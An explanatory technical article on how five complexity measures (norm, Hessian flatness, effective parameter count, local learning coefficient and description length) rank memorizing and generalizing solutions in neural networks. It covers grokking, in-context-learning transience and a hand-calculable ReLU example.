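# How different complexity measures rank memorizing and generalizing solutions in neural networks

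## Five measures of complexity and what they are asked to explain

A neural network computes its outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit a set of training examples. Large networks have more capacity than they need, so very different parameter settings can fit the same examples. Memorizing solutions are settings that fit the data by storing its particular examples or tasks, while generalizing solutions fit it with a rule that also works on examples or tasks outside the training set.

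A network can move between memorizing and generalizing solutions during training. One family of explanations attributes this to a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity, but its proponents measure complexity in different ways: the size of the parameters, the curvature of the loss around them, the number of parameters that matter, the volume of nearby parameter settings that perform almost as well, or the number of bits needed to describe the solution.

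### Two switches in opposite directions

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, so 96 + 2 is 1. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the equations it occurred in. In a run on division, with half the table as training data, training accuracy came close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half, the test set, barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Grokking is this delayed jump in test accuracy, when the network switches from memorizing to generalizing.

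Modular addition has since become the standard test case, but a simpler task makes it easier to see what changes inside the network. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 1,200 random strings of thirty 1s and 0s. The label depended only on whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The network had large weights on all thirty digits while it was memorizing, but by the time it generalized, the weights on the 27 irrelevant digits had shrunk to almost zero.

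The opposite switch, from a generalizing solution to a memorizing one, can occur with in-context learning, a network's ability to solve a new task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. This switch is called transience. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built training data on which a transformer could succeed either by reading the examples in its input or by recalling labels stored in its weights. In-context learning emerged first and then gave way to recall, while the training loss kept falling. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that takes over is a hybrid rather than pure memorization, because it still uses the context to constrain what the network recalls.

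Linear regression gives a cleaner version. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) drew every training sequence from a fixed pool of tasks, each defined by a hidden vector of eight coefficients. A transformer can store the pool and work out which task best matches the sequence, or it can apply ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the coefficients of any task, whether or not it is in the pool. At intermediate task diversity (the number of distinct tasks in the pool), the transformers first approached ridge regression and then specialized to the pool.

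### Misfit plus complexity

The accuracy-complexity explanation gives every candidate solution a score:

score = misfit to the data + complexity term

The favored solution is the one with the lowest score. In grokking, both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so their misfits are nearly equal and the difference in score comes mainly from complexity. In transience, the memorizing solution fits the training data better because it exploits the fact that only certain tasks ever occur. The generalizing solution can then have the lower score only if it is simpler, and it loses this advantage once enough data has accumulated for the memorizing solution's better fit to outweigh its extra complexity. So the explanation requires the generalizing solution to be simpler in both cases, even though the network switches to it in grokking and away from it in transience.

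The score alone does not explain the delay in grokking, because a generalizing solution that is simpler and fits equally well has the better score from the first step. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay with a separate assumption, that the network learns the generalizing solution more slowly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own theory. Their leading-order tradeoff between loss and complexity does not cover transitions that lower complexity at equal loss, and they look to smaller terms in the theory to describe them.

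The scheme is not specific to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method without layers or neurons. They suggested that grokking may be possible wherever complexity and error guide the search for a solution. This leaves open what "complexity" should mean.

### Parameter norm

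The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Weight decay is a training penalty on its square. In the notation of Varma and colleagues, the network minimizes

cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

where cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification and the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. This is already a misfit plus a complexity term. The intuition is that a solution is simple if small weights suffice to carry it out.

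Comparing the norms of two solutions makes sense only when their outputs are the same size. A network that already answers correctly can lower its cross-entropy further by scaling up its logits, the raw scores it gives to the possible answers. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ (ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through). Varma and colleagues therefore compare solutions by efficiency, the norm a solution needs to produce logits of a given size.

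Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. But their million-step run on division used no weight decay, so grokking does not require an explicit norm penalty.

### Flatness and the Hessian

A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss rises little when the parameters move away from it. Researchers usually measure flatness with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue h of H gives the curvature along one direction in parameter space, so a small step of length t in that direction raises the loss by about ½ht².

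The loss Hessian H of a network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues, so researchers summarize them with a single number. The trace, Tr H, is the sum of the eigenvalues and reflects the average curvature across directions. Adding random noise of variance σ² to every parameter raises the loss by about ½σ² · Tr H. The largest eigenvalue measures curvature in the worst direction, where the loss rises fastest. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that targets this worst case by minimizing the highest loss within a small radius of the current parameters.

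Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, uses a form of the Hessian that makes its meaning easier to see. For squared-error loss, at a setting that fits all n training examples exactly,

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ lists how strongly the output on example i responds to each parameter. The trace is then the average squared length of these lists, so a flat solution is one whose outputs on the training examples barely respond to small changes in the parameters.

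Pioneering papers of the 1990s linked flatness to simplicity, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) recounts. They argued that a flat minimum takes less information to describe than a sharp one, because its parameters can be rounded to lower precision without raising the loss much.

### Effective parameter count

The effective parameter count is the number of parameter directions a solution uses, as opposed to the number the network has. The bluntest version is the rank of the Hessian, the number of eigenvalues that differ from zero. Trained networks tend to have a few large eigenvalues and a great many close to zero, which makes the rank sensitive to where one draws the line. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, use a smooth version that goes back to the physicist David MacKay:

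N = Σ h/(h + a)

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian adds about 1 to the sum if it is far above the constant a, and about 0 if it is far below. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) identifies a with the prior precision, which measures how tightly one expects each parameter to sit around zero before seeing any data. N then counts the directions determined by the data rather than the prior. When a linear model has one output per example and fewer examples than parameters, the number of such directions cannot exceed the number of examples.

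Flatness and this count use the same eigenvalues but can rank solutions differently. For example, one solution might have eigenvalues 100, 0 and 0, and another 10, 10 and 10. The second is flatter by both the trace (30 against 100) and the largest eigenvalue (10 against 100), but with a = 1 the first has the lower count, about 0.99 parameters against 2.73.

### Local learning coefficient

The Hessian captures only the quadratic part of the loss, and in neural networks that part vanishes in many directions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) does without the quadratic approximation. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider all parameters near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum's by less than a tolerance ε, and ask how the volume V(ε) of this region shrinks as ε goes to zero. Up to a possible logarithmic factor,

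V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. A low value means that plenty of almost equally good parameters remain even at a tight tolerance. In terms of information, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the region each time the tolerance halves.

Lau and colleagues give two examples of the exponent λ. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of radius √ε with area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, the area shrinks only as ε^¼, so λ = ¼. The Hessian of the second loss at the origin is the zero matrix, so its trace, largest eigenvalue and rank are all zero, as they would be for a constant loss.

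A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around its minimum. For a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 at every minimum. Curvature affects only the constant in front of ε^λ, so two minima of a regular model can have the same LLC but differ in flatness. Neural networks are singular (not regular), and their λ can be well below d/2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) concludes that in this theory "simpler" means a smaller λ, regardless of the number of parameters.

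The role of the LLC, λ, in the score is well established, at least for Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data. With n examples and an average loss L, the neighbourhood of a solution has a score of nL + λ log n, plus smaller terms. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and extending this result to it remains a conjecture with some empirical support. For real networks, researchers estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained ones.

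### Description length

The fifth measure takes the idea of writing a solution down literally. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the model and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the data:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

The second part is the training loss in bits, so this measure is also the sum of a misfit term and a complexity term. Ollivier and Blier (2018) showed in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that deep networks can compress their training data even when the bits needed to encode the parameters are counted.

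The number of bits needed to describe the model depends on what one chooses to encode. One can encode the trained weights, after compression, or a program that computes the same predictions without reference to any network. The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of the function, and no algorithm can compute it in general. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) approximates it from above by writing each strategy as code plus the data it needs, running several standard compressors on the result and keeping the smallest file.

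### What each measure is a property of

| Measure | Formula | What it belongs to | Can it change if the function stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | ‖θ‖² = Σ θᵢ² | a parameter setting | yes |
| Flatness | Tr H, or the largest eigenvalue of H | a parameter setting and the loss around it | yes |
| Effective parameter count | rank of H, or Σ h/(h + a) | a parameter setting and the loss around it | the sum yes; the rank not under rescaling of layers |
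| Local learning coefficient | λ in V(ε) ∝ ε^λ | a parameter setting with a loss and an architecture | not under smooth, invertible changes of parameters; yes with a new architecture |
| Description length | model bits + data bits | a function (program) or a parameter setting (compressed weights) | program no; compressed weights yes |

The last column matters because training changes the parameters, whereas generalization depends only on the function they produce. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by any positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number doesn't change the network's outputs.

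A network with two weights shows that some of these measures can change while the function stays the same. Suppose the network computes v · max(ux, 0) and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with loss ½(output − 1)². Every positive pair with uv = 1 gives the same function and zero loss. The squared norm and the Hessian's only nonzero eigenvalue are both 2 at u = v = 1 and both 100.01 at u = 10 and v = 0.1. The effective count with a = 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.99. The Hessian rank stays at 1, the LLC stays at ½, and the shortest program is the same because the function is the same.

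Dinh and colleagues proved the general case for networks with one hidden layer: for any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, another setting of the weights computes the same function but has an arbitrarily large top Hessian eigenvalue. Maddox and colleagues address this kind of problem by comparing only models with the same parametrization, but this does not resolve the two-weight example, where the architecture never changes. Weight decay helps more, because among all pairs with uv = 1 the norm is smallest at u = v = 1, so the penalty favors one scale. Researchers who claim that the generalizing solution has the lower norm therefore need to specify whether they mean the weights that training reached or the smallest weights that compute the same function.

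Whether weight decay leads to a generalizing solution can also depend on how the network's weights are parameterized. Pearce and colleagues built a network for modular addition that generalized only when at least one weight matrix was written as a product of two smaller ones. When the factors were multiplied out into single matrices, the generalizing solution had a high norm, and weight decay on those matrices did not lead to it.

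Smooth reparametrization doesn't change the LLC, because it alters volumes only by a bounded factor and leaves the exponent the same. The LLC still depends on the architecture, and Lau and colleagues constructed a case where it ranks two functions in the opposite order from program length. Their model has one parameter w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the table, the output changes with the eighth power of w and the squared error with the sixteenth, so λ = 1/16. Near w = 1, where it computes the identity, the output changes in proportion to the distance from 1, so λ = ½. The table therefore has a much lower LLC, even though its program is much longer. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived. They suspect that the two measures may agree more closely in realistic networks,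 where parameters act more like source code than like a control for blending two ready-made functions.

The same difference determines what researchers can measure. Carroll and colleagues could estimate the LLC of their trained transformers but not of ridge regression itself, because a written formula has no parameters to perturb. Wurgaft and colleagues could compress the formula, but they had to assume a simple relation between the length of its program and how complex it is to implement in a transformer.

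### Ranking two solutions and dating a switch

A complexity measure can rank the memorizing and generalizing solutions just by showing which is more complex. Predicting when a network will switch between them also requires the size of the difference, in the same units as the misfit, and how that size changes with the amount of data.

Suppose a memorizing solution fits better by 0.01 units of loss per example. If its complexity term is 50 units larger than the generalizing solution's, the two solutions have the same total of loss plus complexity at 5,000 examples. If the gap is 500 units, the totals are equal at 50,000 examples. Two measures that agree on the ranking can therefore give switch points that differ by a factor of ten. If the complexity gap also grows by 0.02 units with every example, the memorizing solution's total always stays higher, so there is no predicted switch.

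Varma and colleagues argue that a memorizing solution's complexity should grow with the size of the dataset, because the solution has to change with nearly every new training example. A generalizing solution already handles the new example, so its complexity should stay the same. With only a handful of examples, they expect the memorizing solution to be less complex. If they are right, the ranking depends on the size of the dataset, and a measurement at one size establishes it only for that size.

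The "amount of data" also differs between the two switches. In the grokking experiments, the network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The balance between misfit and complexity therefore depends on the size of that set, while the step at which a given run switches depends on how fast the network learns each solution. In the in-context experiments, each step uses new sequences from the same pool of tasks, so evidence for the better-fitting solution accumulates during training, and the balance can shift toward that solution in the middle of a run.

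The measures' different units are a further obstacle. The weight-decay constant α converts the norm's squared parameters into loss, the factor log n converts the LLC, and multiplying by log 2 converts bits into natural-log units of loss. The two common flatness measures, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, have no equally direct conversion. When Bayesian statisticians approximate the loss around a minimum by a quadratic, curvature enters the score through neither measure but as half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, the product of its eigenvalues, which is minus infinity if one eigenvalue is zero. Either flatness measure can still rank two solutions, but predicting when a network switches between them requires a further assumption.

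## How the complexity term sets the predicted switch

Subtracting one solution's score from the other's gives a single number whose sign shows which solution is favored. In Bayesian learning this number is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' probabilities given the data. With n training examples,

log odds of memorizing over generalizing = n · ΔL − ΔC

The loss gap ΔL is the generalizing solution's average loss per example minus the memorizing solution's. The complexity gap ΔC is the memorizing solution's complexity term minus the generalizing solution's. Both gaps are measured in nats, the natural-log counterpart of bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Positive log odds favor the memorizing solution, and the switch point n* is the number of examples at which the log odds are zero.

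If both gaps are positive, as in transience, the favored solution switches from generalizing to memorizing at n*. The value of n* depends on how ΔC changes with n and on how much evidence the network extracts from each example. The cases below all use a loss gap of 0.01 nats, so 100 fully used examples provide one nat of evidence for memorizing.

### Four forms of the complexity term

The simplest complexity gap is a fixed number of nats, ΔK, such as a difference in program length. Then

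n* = ΔK/ΔL

and a gap of 100 nats puts the switch at 10,000 examples. The parameter norm can take this form too. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, start from a Gaussian prior centered on zero, with standard deviation σ for each parameter. This prior adds ‖θ‖²/2σ² to a solution's score, however many examples follow. With σ = 1, a difference of 200 in squared norm is worth 100 nats.

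With the local learning coefficient, the complexity gap is Δλ log n, and the switch point satisfies

n*/log n* = Δλ/ΔL

Above n ≈ 3 the left side rises steadily, so there is at most one switch point in that range. For Δλ = 20, the switch occurs at about 19,800 examples. The penalty on the memorizing solution grows from 138 nats at 1,000 examples to 198 at the switch point, but n · ΔL grows faster and overtakes it there.

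Chen and colleagues tested this formula on a small network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. Its solutions can be drawn as polygons with one corner for each input they represent. They compared a pentagon and a hexagon. Neither is a memorizing solution, but the tradeoff is the same, with the pentagon having a higher loss than the hexagon (0.06874 against 0.04819) and a lower LLC (7 against 8.5). The formula, including a constant difference of 2.75 nats that comes from the prior, predicts the switch to the hexagon at 601 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled parameters from the posterior, the probability distribution over parameters given the data, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples. Without the constant, the formula would predict about 445, so terms that become negligible for very large n can still matter at this scale.

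Both formulas assume that the learner uses all the evidence in every example. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that gradient training wastes some of it. They start from the observation that a network's loss often approaches its floor as a power law, with an excess of A/N^α after N updates. They add up this excess over the N updates and divide by the loss that an ideal Bayesian learner would remove in one update. The result is an effective sample size of γN^(1−α), where the constant γ absorbs details such as the batch size. With a fixed complexity gap, the switch comes at

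N* = (ΔK/γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

For ΔK = 100, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the predicted switch comes after 100 million updates, which supply only as much evidence as 10,000 fully used examples. Lowering α to 0.3 would move the switch to about 520,000 updates, so the prediction is very sensitive to α.

Weight decay behaves differently because its penalty is added to the mean loss, not to the total. Let c be the weight-decay coefficient, since α now stands for the exponent. Multiplying the training objective by n puts it on the same scale as the other forms:

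log odds = n · (ΔL − ½c · Δ‖θ‖²)

where Δ‖θ‖² is the memorizing solution's squared norm minus the generalizing solution's. The sample size multiplies both terms, so it cannot change the sign. The memorizing solution wins if ½c · Δ‖θ‖² is below 0.01 and loses if it is above 0.01, whether there are ten examples or ten million. With c = 0.0001, the tie comes at a difference of 200 in squared norm. In Bayesian terms, this penalty corresponds to a prior with variance 1/(nc), which becomes narrower as the dataset grows.

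More data can therefore change the preference only by changing the norms or the losses. In a network that Harwani constructed, the memorizing solution needs one extra neuron per training example, so its squared norm grows in proportion to n while the generalizing solution's stays constant. Both fit the data perfectly, so ΔL is zero and the preference flips at the dataset size where the norms are equal, regardless of the coefficient c. Memorizing is favored below that size and generalizing above it, which is the reverse of the flip in transience. Varma and colleagues likewise predict that the critical dataset size for grokking should not depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

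The coefficient researchers report often cannot be used directly in this formula. AdamW, a common optimizer in grokking experiments, shrinks the parameters by a set fraction at each step, separately from the gradient of the loss. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that this is not equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss. In their runs on addition modulo 97 with weight decay 1.0, the squared norm averaged 2,648 when the network had memorized the data and 266 after it generalized. If 1.0 were a penalty coefficient, the penalty would be 1,191 nats per example higher for the memorizing network, whereas guessing at random among 97 answers gives a loss of only 4.6 nats.

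The table compares the four forms at a loss gap of 0.01 nats.

| Form | Complexity gap in the example | Switch point | Switch point if the gap doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of nats | ΔK = 100 | 10,000 examples | 20,000 |
| LLC | Δλ = 20 | about 19,800 examples | about 42,600 |
| Fixed number of nats, discounted evidence | ΔK = 100, α = 0.5, γ = 1 | 100 million updates | 400 million |
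| Weight decay on the mean loss | ½c · Δ‖θ‖², compared with 0.01 | none from sample size alone | none from sample size alone |

### How disagreements between measures change the prediction

Complexity measures disagree most seriously when one ranks the memorizing solution as more complex and another ranks it as simpler. If the memorizing solution fits better, the first measure predicts a switch from generalizing to memorizing, while the second predicts no switch because the memorizing solution has both lower loss and lower complexity from the start. Carroll and colleagues expect the second case when the pool contains only a few tasks, because storing them should give both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression. Training should then go straight to the memorizing solution.

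When the two solutions have equal losses, as they nearly do in grokking, the sign of the complexity gap alone determines which one is favored. Measures that give gaps of opposite sign therefore predict switches in opposite directions. A measure can also be equal for both solutions, as the Hessian trace is in Harwani's network when their weights have the same scale. This measure of flatness then gives no reason to expect a switch in either direction.

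When measures agree on which solution is simpler but disagree on the size of the complexity gap, the form of the complexity term determines how far apart their predicted switch points, n*, are. Doubling the gap doubles n* if the gap is a fixed number of nats, and slightly more than doubles it for the LLC. If evidence grows only as the square root of training time, doubling the gap quadruples n*.

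Disagreements between measures about the size of the complexity gap ΔK can be hard to detect when researchers fit the conversion constant γ to their data. The discounted formula depends on ΔK and γ only through their ratio, so a measure that overstates every gap by a factor of three fits equally well with a γ three times as large. Researchers can use observed switch times to detect this error only if they estimate γ from something other than the switch.

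Measures can also differ in how the complexity gap grows with the number of examples, so two measures may predict the same switch at one loss gap and different switches at another. At a loss gap of 0.01, an LLC gap of 20 and a fixed gap of 198 nats both predict a switch at about 19,800 examples. If the loss gap falls to 0.001, the fixed gap predicts a switch at 198,000 examples and the LLC gap at about 248,000. Researchers could distinguish the two forms by observing switches at several loss gaps, but not from a single switch.

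Increasing the number of tasks can move the predicted switches further apart. If storing each additional task takes the same number of nats, ΔK grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. With a constant loss gap, n* then grows linearly with the number of tasks when the network uses all the evidence, and with its square when α = 0.5. The loss gap also shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool more closely resembles the full range of possible tasks, so n* grows even faster. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that as the loss gap approaches zero, the predicted time to the switch can approach infinity. The network would then keep generalizing however long it trained.

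### Sample size and training time

All of these switch points are numbers of examples, except the one with discounted evidence, but grokking happens on a fixed dataset. A network trained on half of the addition table modulo 97 has about 4,700 examples throughout training, so comparing that number with the critical dataset size does not give the step at which the network switches.

Varma and colleagues illustrated the difference with a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables, one memorizing and one generalizing, compete to produce the output. Gradient descent adjusts how strongly each table contributes. The generalizing table had the lower norm, and grokking occurred when its contribution also grew more slowly at first. When they set the two learning speeds equal, the delay disappeared, even though the generalizing table still had the lower norm.

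Training settings have a similar effect in real networks. Truong and colleagues held the task and the share of training data fixed and varied only the optimizer's settings. The average step at which the network generalized fell from 12,700 at weight decay 0.1 to 2,100 at weight decay 1.0. In a separate series, it rose from 840 to about 100,000 as they lowered the learning rate by a factor of 20.

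They propose a formula for the delay itself:

delay ∝ log(squared norm when memorizing / squared norm when generalizing) / (learning rate × weight decay)

Weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fixed fraction at every step, so the time to close a gap depends on the ratio of the norms. With a proportionality constant of 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0, a tenfold ratio gives a delay of about 2,300 steps, and doubling the ratio adds only about 700. The norm therefore enters this formula quite differently from how a complexity gap enters n*. The formula is only approximate. The 20-fold cut in learning rate made grokking take about 120 times as long, whereas inverse proportion would make it take 20 times as long.

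Knowing the norm at which a network generalizes is not enough to predict when it will generalize. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) used a different architecture and varied the learning rate tenfold at a weight decay of 3. The norm at which the network generalized stayed between 48.7 and 49.1, but the time it took to reach that norm changed sevenfold.

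In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the LLC to rank solutions on a fixed dataset and treat the timing of the switch as a separate matter of optimization. They apply this Bayesian measure to ordinary training because, they argue, noisy gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a posterior.

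Treating training steps as n is more natural in the in-context experiments, where sample size and training time increase together, but it is still an extra assumption. A Bayesian learner compares all parameter settings at every sample size, whereas gradient descent has to move from its current setting. Chen and colleagues ran gradient descent on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favor the hexagon over the pentagon, but did not observe that switch during training. They suggest that the two solutions may be too far apart in parameter space or separated by a region of high loss.

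They do conjecture a link in the other direction, that every switch during training has a Bayesian counterpart at some sample size. Grokking is a difficult case for this conjecture because, when the two solutions have equal loss, only the smaller terms in the score, such as the constant, can produce a switch. For example, if the generalizing solution has an LLC lower by 20 but a constant term higher by 100 nats, the scores are equal at log n = 5, or about 148 examples. The score would favor the generalizing solution only on datasets larger than that, which still wouldn't determine the step at which a network trained on one dataset generalizes.

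The discount that Wurgaft and colleagues apply explicitly converts updates into samples, but the conversion depends on how the network is trained. They found that gradually lowering the learning rate brought transformers closer to the predicted path from generalizing to memorizing. This effect faded in their longest runs, and the last two switches they observed deviated from the prediction as progress toward memorizing slowed.

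## A small network in which every measure can be calculated

In a trained network, researchers can only estimate most of the five measures. Harwani constructed two solutions simple enough to specify weight by weight, so their norm, Hessian and LLC can all be calculated by arithmetic. Harwani acknowledges that the network is much simpler than a transformer, but estimation errors cannot explain any disagreement between the measures here.

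### One neuron per example or one per pattern

Each input x is a string of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two, y = x₁x₂. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

f(x) = Σ aⱼ · max(wⱼ·x + bⱼ, 0)

Neuron j has d incoming weights wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The training loss is half the mean squared error.

The memorizing solution has one neuron for each training example xᵢ, with

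wᵢ = r·xᵢ, bᵢ = −r(d − 1), aᵢ = yᵢ/r

where r is a positive scale. On its own example, the neuron receives rd − r(d − 1) = r, which the output weight turns into the correct label yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one coordinate, so the neuron receives −r or less and stays inactive. The network therefore outputs the right label on every training example and 0 on every other input.

The generalizing solution has one neuron for each pattern of +1s and −1s in the first C coordinates. The neuron for pattern z has incoming weights r·z₁ to r·z_C on those coordinates and zero on the rest, a bias of −r(C − 1) and an output weight of z₁z₂/r. Every input matches exactly one pattern and activates only that pattern's neuron, at level r, so the output is always x₁x₂. C = 2 is enough and requires four neurons. A larger C also gives the right answer on every input, but it uses extra neurons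 to distinguish coordinates that don't affect the answer.

The construction comes from *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023), which used the same target, a similar memorizing network and the four-neuron solution. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) added the larger values of C.

### Equal trace, unequal norm

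Harwani's theorem has three parts, the last of which concerns the memorizing solution's stability under SAM. The first part gives both solutions the same Hessian trace:

Tr H = r² + (d + 1)/r²

The trace is the average squared length of the gradients gᵢ, one for each training example. Only one neuron is active on any example, so only that neuron's d + 2 parameters have nonzero derivatives. The derivative with respect to its output weight is r, and the derivatives with respect to its bias and its d incoming weights are all ±1/r. Squaring and adding them gives the formula. Each example's gradient is squared separately, so the trace doesn't depend on how many examples activate the same neuron.

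The norm adds up neurons instead of examples. With A_k = k + (k − 1)², the squared norms are

memorizing: n(A_d·r² + 1/r²)
generalizing: 2^C(A_C·r² + 1/r²)

The four-neuron generalizing solution therefore has the lower norm when n is greater than the second expression divided by the value of the first at n = 1, which is the second part of the theorem. For d = 10 and r = 1, this threshold is 0.17 when C = 2, so the generalizing solution has the lower norm even with one training example. When C = 9, the number of examples must be at least 412.

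### All five measures on one training set

Let d = 10, C = 2 and r = 1, and let the training set be the 512 inputs with an even number of −1s, half of all 1,024 possible inputs. Each of the four patterns then covers 128 training examples. Both solutions fit in a network with 512 neurons and 6,144 parameters. The generalizing solution leaves 508 of these neurons at zero, and they don't affect any of the measures.

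Harwani's formulas give the norms, the traces and the memorizing solution's eigenvalues. The other figures in the table are not in the paper and were calculated directly.

| Measure | Memorizing | Generalizing | Lower for | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 47,104 | 16 | generalizing | Harwani |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 | tie | Harwani |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 12/512 ≈ 0.023 | 1 | memorizing | Harwani for memorizing, direct calculation for generalizing |
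| Hessian rank | 512 | 36 | generalizing | direct calculation |
| LLC of the training loss | 256 | 18 | generalizing | direct calculation |
| Bits to store the solution | 512 × 11 = 5,632 | fewer than 10, plus a constant | generalizing | direct calculation |

The incoming weights, bias and output weight of each memorizing neuron contribute 10 + 81 + 1 = 92 to the squared norm. Those of each generalizing neuron contribute 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

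The eigenvalues depend on how the examples share neurons. In the memorizing solution, each example's gradient involves a different neuron, so the gradients are orthogonal and each produces one eigenvalue of 12/512. In the generalizing solution, 128 examples share each neuron. Their gradients are the same for four of the neuron's twelve parameters: the output weight, the bias and the two relevant incoming weights. Together, these four produce one eigenvalue of 4 × 128/512 = 1. The derivatives for the eight irrelevant weights change sign from example to example and produce eight eigenvalues of 128/512 = ¼. The four neurons therefore have 4 eigenvalues of 1 and 32 of ¼, which add up to 12.

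The LLC here is half the number of independent quantities that the training loss depends on. Near the memorizing solution, the output on example i depends on a single number, aᵢ(wᵢ·xᵢ + bᵢ). The loss is therefore a sum of 512 independent squares, so the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^256, and the LLC is 256. In the generalizing solution, nine numbers determine a neuron's outputs on its 128 examples, one for the level they share and one for the effect of each of the eight irrelevant coordinates. The four neurons have 36 such numbers in total, so the LLC is 18.

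Here the LLC is exactly half the Hessian rank. Cullen and colleagues proved the same relation for networks approximated as linear in their parameters, and interpret 2λ as an effective dimension. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) call a model "minimally singular" when the loss is constant along some directions and quadratic in the rest. For such a model, the LLC gives no information beyond the Hessian rank.

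The smooth effective parameter count, Σ h/(h + a), also ranks the generalizing solution as simpler, but the size of the gap depends on how the loss is scaled. With a = 1 and the eigenvalues of the average loss, the count is 11.7 for the memorizing solution and 8.4 for the generalizing one. With the eigenvalues of the total loss, which are 512 times larger, the counts are 473 and 36. The order is the same for every positive a, because h/(h + a) levels off as h grows, so spreading a fixed trace over more eigenvalues raises the count.

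The figures in bits depend on the choice of code. A plain list of the training set takes 5,632 bits, because each of its 512 entries has ten bits for the input and one for the label. A program for x₁x₂ needs two four-bit numbers to name the coordinates, plus a constant number of bits for the code that multiplies them. This training set is unusually regular, so a program much shorter than the list can compute the memorizing solution by outputting x₁x₂ if the number of −1s is even and 0 otherwise. For a random set of 512 inputs, specifying the set takes about 1,019 bits, and the labels can then be computed from x₁x₂. The memorizing solution's description length can therefore range from slightly more than the generalizing solution's to 5,632 bits.

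### Why the largest eigenvalue reverses the ranking

The loss is an average over n examples, so if only one example constrains a direction in parameter space, the curvature in that direction is divided by n. If many examples constrain the same direction, their curvatures add up before the division. The four-neuron solution needs few neurons because examples share them, so the same sharing that keeps it small also raises the largest eigenvalue.

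*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in trained networks and called it neural shattering. Training with a large learning rate produced neurons that had large weights but were active on very few inputs, so they barely affected the curvature of the loss. The mean squared error was about 1.105, compared with about 0.055 with a penalty on the squared norm.

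Liang and colleagues also proved that a low largest eigenvalue implies generalization given enough data, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the input dimension. With n examples in d dimensions, the worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), so at d = 10 halving it can take about 45 times as many examples. Low-norm solutions don't need exponentially more data as the dimension grows. The theorems concern inputs spread through a ball, while the inputs here are the corners of a cube. Even so, the memorizing solution here is an extreme case of shattering, since each neuron is active on only one of the 512 training examples.

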